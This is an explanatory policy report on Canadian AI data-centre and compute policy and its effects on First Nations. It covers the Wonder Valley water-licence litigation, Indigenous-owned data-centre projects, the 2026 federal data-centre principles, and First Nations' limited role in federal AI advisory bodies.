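Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, which has about 4,000 members, has reserve land near the Smoky River. It also claims rights throughout Treaty 8 territory, which covers northern Alberta and some neighbouring areas under an 1899 agreement between the Crown and First Nations. Chief Sheldon Sunshine told the Investigative Journalism Foundation that he learned of the project on social media, at the same time as the public. A province normally has to consult before selling Crown land, and the Nation says Alberta evaded this requirement through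 its deals with Greenview, according to *Absolute failure* (Canada's National Observer, 2026).

The main dispute is about water. In April 2025 Alberta gave Greenview a licence to take 6 million cubic metres a year from the Smoky River, enough for the project's early stages. Alberta's Aboriginal Consultation Office had decided in November 2024 that this amount was too small to trigger the duty to consult. According to Walker (2026), in *O’Leary Digital appeal adds new front*, nobody told the Nation, which obtained the decision only in January 2026 after a disclosure order. In February 2025, four days after Greenview applied for the licence, the minister for Indigenous relations had told the Nation that there was no application.

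Six million cubic metres a year is about 190 litres a second on average. That may be a small part of a large river's average flow, but it matters more in a drought. The full 7.5 GW would need 24 million cubic metres a year, according to Appel in *O’Leary data centre faces setback in court*. If Alberta considers each stage separately, it could find every new withdrawal too small to require consultation while the total quadruples.

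The Nation also appealed to Alberta's Environmental Appeals Board. On 17 April 2026 the board ruled that the licence did not directly affect the Nation, which therefore had no standing to appeal, as Zwick (2026), in *First Nations appeal on Wonder Valley water dismissed*, reported. That left the courts, where the Nation has asked for three judicial reviews:

| Filed | What Alberta decided | Why the Nation objects |
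|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | To license the water withdrawal | Alberta did not consult it |
| September 2026 | To exempt the project from an environmental impact assessment | It calls the exemption irrational, unfair and a breach of Alberta's constitutional obligations |
| October 2026 | To consult at the "lowest possible level" | It had only 15 working days to respond to the project plans |

O'Leary Digital tried to have the first case thrown out because the Nation had not served it with the court papers. To show that the case directly affected it, the company relied on its purchase agreement with Greenview, but only five of the 59 pages were readable in the copy it gave the court. On 13 August 2026 Justice P.K. Johal refused to throw out the case or let the company join it, noting that the Nation had not known O'Leary Digital existed when it filed the case. Greenview says the hidden passages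 contain commercial information that Alberta's access law protects.

O'Leary Digital appealed on 21 August and says its plans have not changed. The court is due to hear the water case in December 2026. It has not yet decided whether Alberta had to consult, and the August ruling did not cancel the licence or stop the project.

Alberta says it has not let any data centre bypass an environmental assessment. A spokesman said the law determines which projects need one, and the others must still get permits and submit technical studies, according to Connect CRE's *Alberta, Feds Waive Further Impact Assessments on Mihta Askiy Data Centre Project*. David Wright, a law professor at the University of Calgary, objected that governments were retreating from environmental assessment just as a resource-intensive new industry arrived. Permits are a safeguard, but each usually covers one kind of impact,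 while a full assessment can consider water, heat, emissions and treaty rights together. Sunshine has asked for the designs and technical reports so his Nation can assess them itself.

Winning in court might not stop the project. *Provincial Environmental Appeal Boards* (Bankes, 2015) reports that courts rarely cancel a decision because a government failed to consult. In 2010, Alberta's Court of Appeal found that the province had a duty to consult two First Nations about a water plan but still rejected their challenge (Bankes, 2010, *Water management planning and the Crown's duty to consult and accommodate*). The Fort Nelson First Nation succeeded in British Columbia in 2015, when an appeal board revoked an energy company's licence to take 2.5 million cubic metres of water a year because of both the failure to consult and the licence's poor technical basis (Bankes, 2015). Even if the court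 cancels Greenview's licence, Alberta could consult Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation properly and then issue a new one over its objections.

### Wonder Valley and the federal plan

There is no public sign that Ottawa has funded Wonder Valley or given it "sovereign" status, although critics connect it with AI for All. Maleki mentions neither funding nor sovereign status. The developers negotiating with the federal government have proposed at most 2.3 GW in total, less than a third of Wonder Valley's planned size, so their projects cannot include the full campus, though they could in theory include a small first phase.

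The disputed decisions are also Alberta's, so the case is little evidence of how Ottawa treats First Nations in its own compute programme. But a federally supported data centre could face a similar dispute, because it would still need provincial approvals. Torys advised applicants for federal support to consider provincial regulatory risk too.

Ottawa has some influence through its own impact assessments, and has been negotiating an agreement with Alberta on how the two governments co-operate on them. Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation's *Comments on Draft Co-operation Agreement between Alberta and Canada* (2026) raised "significant questions and concerns" about what the agreement would mean for industrial development in the Nation's territory.

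### First Nations as owners and hosts

Some First Nations want data centres and are trying to own them. Woodland Cree First Nation has a 51% stake in Mihta Askiy, a planned data centre about 40 kilometres northeast of Peace River, Alberta. Sovereign Digital Infrastructure, a Calgary company, owns the other 49%. The partners plan to buy a partly finished power plant and develop it into a 650 MW gas-fired plant to supply the data centre. Chief Isaac Laboucan-Avirom told the Western Standard that the project reflected the Nation's role as "stewards of the land" and as leaders in innovation.

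A 51% stake would normally entitle Woodland Cree to just over half the profits, but it may not give the Nation control. According to the Government of Alberta, the company leading the project is a wholly owned subsidiary of Sovereign Digital Infrastructure. This subsidiary is the general partner, which in a limited partnership usually runs the business while the other partners invest and share the profits. Woodland Cree may have negotiated vetoes over major decisions, such as a sale or the choice of customers. Without them, the Nation could own most of the data centre but have little say in how it operates.

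Alberta exempted Mihta Askiy from an environmental impact assessment, as it did Wonder Valley. The federal review took 64 days and ended without a full assessment, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada provides early decision on Mihta Askiy Data Center Project* (2026). The agency reasoned that existing laws would deal with the harms within federal jurisdiction. The partners still need permits.

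A project owned by one Nation can also affect another, and the owner's consent does not settle its neighbour's concerns. Duncan's First Nation, whose traditional territory centres on the Peace River, asked the federal agency to consider its concerns about neighbouring Woodland Cree's Mihta Askiy project. It described the river as fundamental to its way of life.

George Gordon First Nation has a smaller role in the 300 MW data centre that Bell is building near Regina. Bell calls its national network sovereign, but this site is meant to serve two American companies, Cerebras and CoreWeave, according to Connect CRE. George Gordon Developments, the Nation's business arm, will oversee site services and help Indigenous companies and workers get contracts and jobs. Hemmadi reported that waste heat from the data centre may also warm a housing development the Nation has proposed. Policy Options found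 no public record of the Nation holding an ownership stake and argues that such stakes should be standard, as in Cedar LNG, a British Columbia gas project in which the Haisla Nation owns 50.1%.

Not everyone in the Nation supports the project. Janna Pratt, a member who lives in Regina, told Raine (2026), in *New AI Data Centre sparks concerns*, that she worried about consultation, noise and pollution. She also said the data centre would limit how the Nation could use land it bought across the road in 2019. Bell expects to create 80 permanent jobs, and Pratt thinks one or two might go to members of the Nation. A *Formal Request for Designation* asked the federal environment minister to order a full assessment, alleging that the project had bypassed the Nation's land code and that there had been no community vote. A land code normally governs a First Nation's own reserve land, so it may not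 apply to Bell's site. Even if it doesn't, the complaint raises the question of whether a council's agreement is enough when members object.

Bell's project appears to need much less water than Wonder Valley. The Government of Saskatchewan says the project's closed-loop cooling system will not draw on municipal supplies.

Malahat Nation, on Vancouver Island, had already planned 30 MW of AI data centres with DMG Blockchain Solutions. The two have since signed a memorandum for a utility, majority-owned by Malahat, that would supply electricity and gas to projects on the Nation's lands. A utility could earn money from several customers, so the Nation would depend less on the success of a single data centre.

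None of these commercial projects would automatically give a First Nation control over its own data. Wiikwemkoong Unceded Territory, on Manitoulin Island in Ontario, has installed a data centre to gain that control and to preserve and share Anishinaabe language and knowledge. Michael McCormick, the community's chief technology officer, said outside systems had left it vulnerable over "ownership and access", according to Baxtel's *Canadian Indian Reserve Wiikwemkoong Installs Data Center*. The data centre gives Wiikwemkoong possession of its data in the OCAP sense, which a share of Mihta Askiy's profits would not.

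### The federal principles of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 the federal government published five principles for data centres in ISED's *Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles* (2026). They apply whether or not the government considers a data centre sovereign.

Under the principles, developers must pay to connect and supply their data centres, including any new power plants and grid upgrades their projects require. If a data centre needed a $300 million transmission line, for example, the developer would pay for it, rather than a million utility customers paying $300 each. The bill would be harder to divide if the line also served a growing town, because developers owe only the costs "directly attributable" to their projects.

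Developers must use as little fresh water as they can, protect local supplies, and measure and report their use. The government sets no limit on volume, so a developer could take 6 million cubic metres a year and still claim to have used as little as it could.

Data centres must bring lasting benefits to host communities and Indigenous rights holders. These might include jobs, training, contracts for Indigenous businesses and access to compute. Developers have to consult both groups early about what they want.

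**Transparency.** Developers must give local governments and Indigenous communities clear, independently verifiable information about a project's effects. They may keep commercial information confidential, and Greenview gives this as the reason for the redactions in its agreement with O'Leary Digital.

**Strategic value.** Projects must benefit Canada, for example through investment, tax revenue or compute for Canadian organisations. Data centres that handle sensitive data or essential services must meet "appropriate requirements" for Canadian legal protection and reliable access. The principles do not require Canadian ownership, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed them.

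The principles do not mention free, prior and informed consent. A developer could meet with a First Nation early, offer it jobs and contracts, and still build the data centre if the Nation refused. Developers must also "respect local approval processes", but at Wonder Valley the local government is selling the land and holds the water licence.

Although the government uses "must" throughout, the principles have no legal force. Twenty-three companies have signed, according to CP24's *Why federal guidelines for AI data centres are facing pushback* (2026). The 19 that Hemmadi lists do not include O'Leary Digital. Dru Jay of the Council of Canadians, an advocacy group, told CP24 that a company could break its commitments without federal consequences. Evan Solomon replied that it was still useful for industry leaders to recognise high community standards from the start. The government intends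 the principles to work alongside existing provincial, municipal and Indigenous rules, according to Lexpert's *Canada establishes responsible data centre development principles*.

Public commitments can help a community shame a company that breaks them, but they work best on companies that care about their reputation in Canada. Conflicts have continued since September. In December an energy company apologised to Bigstone Cree Nation over the company's proposed gas plant and data centre near Wabasca, Alberta (Khanna, 2026, *Energy firm apologizes to Bigstone Cree Nation*).

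Ottawa could make the principles binding on some developers without passing a law. It could write them into the contracts behind its 500 MW pledge, add a requirement for First Nations' consent, and withhold payment from developers that broke the terms. Developers that needed no federal money could ignore those conditions, so the provinces would still decide who gets the land and water for most of the 20 GW.

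## Who takes part in the decisions, and when

Critics of AI for All argue that First Nations get a say only after Ottawa has made the important choices. The order of events supports them on compute, because Ottawa committed $2 billion to it about a year and a half before asking the public what a new AI strategy should contain. The published record shows no step at which a First Nations, Inuit or Métis body had the power to decide.

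| Date | Step | Known part of First Nations, Inuit or Métis bodies | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Budget 2024 commits $2 billion to compute | Can ask for money beforehand, as any group can | Advise |
| September 2025 | Solomon names a 28-member task force | One member, from a First Nations organisation | Advise |
| October 2025 | Public consultation | Open to anyone; no published count | Advise |
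| November 2025 | Budget 2025 adds $925.6 million | Can ask beforehand | Advise |
| Early 2026 | ISED summarises what it heard | No named part in writing it | None |
| June 2026 | AI for All | Leaders whom the government does not name | Advise |
| October 2026 | Carney launches a national council | No designated seat | None as bodies |
| November 2026 | Budget 2026 promises access to 500 MW | Can ask beforehand | Advise |

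The budget rows are weak evidence of exclusion, because cabinet writes every federal budget, and universities and data-centre companies don't get to decide either. But Budget 2025 came out on 4 November, four days after the consultation closed, so officials can hardly have used the public's answers to decide on the $925.6 million. They invited proposals for large data centres in January, the same quarter in which they published their summary of those answers.

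### The consultation and the task force

ISED ran the consultation from 1 to 31 October 2025. More than 11,300 people and organisations took part, a record for the department, and gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) lists all the questions, and none mentions Indigenous peoples. One was how much sovereign compute Canada will need and "in what formats", which assumes it needs some. Participants could still raise any topic.

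ISED gives figures for participants' age, sector and location but not Indigenous identity, so it is impossible to tell how many were Indigenous. Only 3,132 participants gave a location, including about five in Yukon and two in the Northwest Territories. Nunavut, where most people are Inuit, is not listed, but some people there may have replied, since the published shares add up to only about 87%.

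ISED also received close to 300 letters and policy papers, which it sorted into private individuals, academics, businesses, government organisations and non-government organisations. First Nations governments had no category of their own here either, so a letter from a band council could have gone under government or non-government organisations.

ISED sorted the answers with four language models, one from Cohere and three from American companies, and had staff check the results. It reports that the system put at least 90% of responses in the right category, so up to 6,460 could be in the wrong one. Among this many responses, a concern that only 50 people raise can easily be missed. Outside researchers suggested ways to improve the search for minority opinions, and the summary did include Indigenous data sovereignty.

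The task force had more direct influence, since its members wrote 32 reports for the government. One of its 28 members, Natiea Vinson, runs the First Nations Technology Council, a non-profit in British Columbia. Vinson was in the group on education and skills, while two technology executives and a researcher on sovereign AI made up the group on infrastructure. No member came from an Inuit or Métis organisation. In its summary of the reports, ISED mentions Indigenous peoples once, in a closing list of priorities.

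One member in 28 is 3.6%, while Indigenous people made up about 5% of Canada's population in the 2021 census. A second member would have more than matched their share. IAPP's *Rethinking Privacy Through Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2026), a conference session for privacy professionals, argues against counting members this way because Indigenous data sovereignty is about a Nation's authority to decide. It says people often mistake this for a matter of diversity or inclusion. Vinson could tell the government what First Nations wanted but could not consent on behalf of several hundred of them.

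### From the summary to the strategy

ISED's summary lists "Indigenous data sovereignty principles" among the things respondents wanted Canada to focus on. They share a bullet point with transparent governance and risk-based regulation, and the summary does not define them or mention OCAP. It also reports that Indigenous communities and other Canadians feared losing control of their creative works to AI, and that participants wanted developers to get permission first and pay fairly.

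The strategy funds programmes for several other items on the same list, including computing capacity, AI literacy and support for top researchers. On Indigenous data sovereignty, it includes a plan to "develop shared AI training standards for Indigenous data" and to support self-determination in Indigenous settings. The government also promised that AI tools built in Canada would protect Indigenous cultural and linguistic expression, but it did not adopt the request for permission and payment.

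ISED had written down the request for Indigenous data sovereignty by early 2026, months before the strategy came out, so the request did not fail because it came too late. The government was free to leave it out. The government may not have singled out First Nations, because risk-based regulation was in the same bullet point and the strategy, which has few binding rules, did little about that either. An earlier consultation would probably have ended the same way unless someone outside the government had the power to insist that the request be included.

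Solomon says the government consulted Indigenous leaders and national chiefs while preparing the strategy, according to *IA et désinformation*, a November 2026 article from the parliamentary broadcaster CPAC. In his message at the front of the strategy, he mentions hearing from First Nations, Métis and Inuit leaders. He does not name them in either place, so the government may have consulted more widely than the record shows. It could clarify this by publishing a list of the meetings and what each organisation asked for.

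CPAC also says the strategy includes data sovereignty for everyone. That could mean only that Canadians' data stays under Canadian law, which would give a Nation no say over its members' records.

The government has promised to keep reviewing the strategy, so later advice could still change it. ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) describes a second consultation, which ran from 23 July to 23 September 2026, twice as long as the first. One of its five topics is better information about how companies develop AI systems. New rules on this could help a Nation find out whether a developer had trained a model on the Nation's stories, but they would not let the Nation refuse that use.

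### The Prime Minister's council

Carney launched the Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence on 2 October 2026. Its job is to advise on how AI for All should develop, including adoption, "national champions", sovereign infrastructure, safety and the protection of democracy, according to *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

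It has 13 members. The Canadian Press' *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026) gives the backgrounds of several. Yoshua Bengio, Sanja Fidler and Gillian Hadfield are AI researchers. Jordan Jacobs co-founded the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, Eric Lamarre advises the consulting firm McKinsey, and Louis Vachon is a former banker. Jody Thomas was national security adviser, and Senator Thomas Pitfield was Carney's principal secretary. The others are Ajay Agrawal, John Graham, Valérie Pisano, Michelle Zatlyn and, ex officio, Patrick Pichette.

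Agrawal and Pichette were also on the task force. Vinson, the only head of a First Nations organisation on the task force, did not move to the new council. ISED says the task force has finished its work, so Vinson's seat no longer exists.

The council can only advise, while ministers and their departments remain responsible for decisions. A small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, supports it. The council could still have a lot of influence, because Carney plans to help set its agenda, especially where departments' responsibilities overlap. First Nations data is one example. Health Canada and Indigenous Services Canada hold some of it, the Treasury Board oversees the access-to-information rules, and ISED runs the AI programmes. The council could take up the subject if Carney wanted it to, but a First Nation has no way to put it on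 the agenda.

Some members also have a stake in the strategy they will help revise. In it, the government describes Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, as a national asset and praises a US$100 million fund that Pichette's firm, Inovia Capital, launched with Mila. These ties are hard to avoid in a small industry, but they are a good reason to add members from outside it.

In September 2025, the same month that Solomon set up the task force, Carney appointed an Indigenous Advisory Council for the new Major Projects Office, which deals with large construction projects (Jerome, 2025, *PM announces Indigenous Advisory Council membership for new Major Projects Office*). ISED's overview of federal AI advisory bodies lists no equivalent council.

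This is the case even though the Liberal government has appointed several councils on AI. The Canadian Press counts the new one as at least the fourth, after groups on labour and culture. On 19 November ministers named the members of another, on AI and culture, according to Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026). That council might discuss AI copies of songs and ceremonies, but health and housing records would probably fall outside its work.

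### What campaigners and Indigenous leaders want

In an October 2026 open letter, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, AI by All asks Carney and his ministers to widen the national council to include labour, disability groups, young people, human rights organisations and others whom AI affects. It separately asks for Indigenous participation on a "Nation-to-Nation basis" that First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments and organisations would help design. Separating the two requests makes sense because a First Nation's council, unlike a charity, is a government.

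The campaigners call the 2025 consultation a 30-day "sprint". They want permanent participation instead of consultation "after major decisions have already been shaped". Their letter is good evidence of what they want, but there is no reliable count of how many people agree with them. The signature counter on the campaign's page has shown zero, which could mean that nobody had signed yet or that the counter had failed to load.

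The Indigenous leaders CPAC interviewed in November were more concerned with AI's effects on their people than with who sits on the council. Josie Nepinak, president of the Native Women's Association of Canada, wants safeguards to keep AI from spreading racism and negative stereotypes. She is especially worried about Indigenous women, who face the greatest risk of violence. Larry Sault, a councillor of the Mississaugas of the Credit First Nation, fears that his 14-year-old grandchildren can't tell whether what they read on their phones is true.

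Carmen Jones, who directs research and data management at the Chiefs of Ontario, objects to people taking ceremonies from the internet and using AI to interpret them. The interpretations may be wrong or include invented details. Brian Ritchie, a member of Chapleau Cree First Nation, has built a system meant to address this problem. His company, kama.ai, organises traditional teachings in a graph of linked information, and he says it never blends them with other material.

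A seat on Carney's council would do little about Jones's complaint, because a foreign developer can copy a video of a ceremony without asking anyone in Ottawa. Preventing that would require rules that bind developers, or communities would have to keep the recordings offline. The federal government also had two years to consider these concerns before the strategy came out, since the Chiefs of Ontario warned of "algorithmic discrimination" in a 2024 report on First Nations and AI.

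### A seat, a right to refuse and a separate institution

People who want First Nations to have a greater role in AI policy may be asking for a seat on an advisory council, a legal right to refuse, or institutions that First Nations run with their own budgets. Each of these would have changed a different decision.

A First Nations seat on the national council might have changed the Compute Access Fund's definition of a sovereign supplier. Solomon announced the definition on 26 November, eight weeks after Carney launched the council. A First Nations member could have pointed out that none of the definition's conditions concerned the people whom the data describes, and suggested one that did. Solomon could have said no, and it is not known whether he asked the council at all. But a definition is easy to fix before publication, so even advice that ministers can ignore is worth having.

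A government may wrongly treat one member's presence as everyone's agreement. A First Nations member could not speak for Inuit or Métis, or even for every First Nation.

A right to refuse would have mattered more for VITAL, the hospital data platform. In June the government committed $100 million to expand it but published no step at which a Nation could withhold its members' records from research. With a right to refuse, Nations in the five new provinces could have set terms before hospitals connected, even if none of their members had ever sat on a federal council.

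The same right would not have stopped the $2 billion for compute in Budget 2024, because a Nation can claim a right to refuse the use of its own data or land, but not the federal budget. The Nation might have had a say over where one of the resulting data centres went, or over what data researchers put on the supercomputer.

**Separate institutions** could have been in place before the VITAL decision if Ottawa had kept funding the First Nations regional data centres. The first phase cost $50.1 million, or about $19 million a year. Five more years at that rate would have cost just under $100 million, about what the government is now giving VITAL. That money would have paid for planning teams, though working centres with secure servers would cost more. The teams could have negotiated with VITAL for many Nations at once, but without a right to refuse, they would have had to rely on persuasion.

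The right is also hard to use without the institution. If a Nation received 60 requests a year for its data, and each took 25 hours to read, discuss and answer, the work would take 1,500 hours, nearly a full-time job. Ten Nations that shared a regional centre could split the cost of one technical review of each request, and each Nation's council could still make its own decision.

An institution that depends on Ottawa to renew its funding every few years is not very independent, because Ottawa can close it by letting the funding lapse. A long-term funding agreement would give its managers time to hire specialists and buy equipment. The government already accepts this reasoning for data-centre builders and is offering them long-term purchase commitments.
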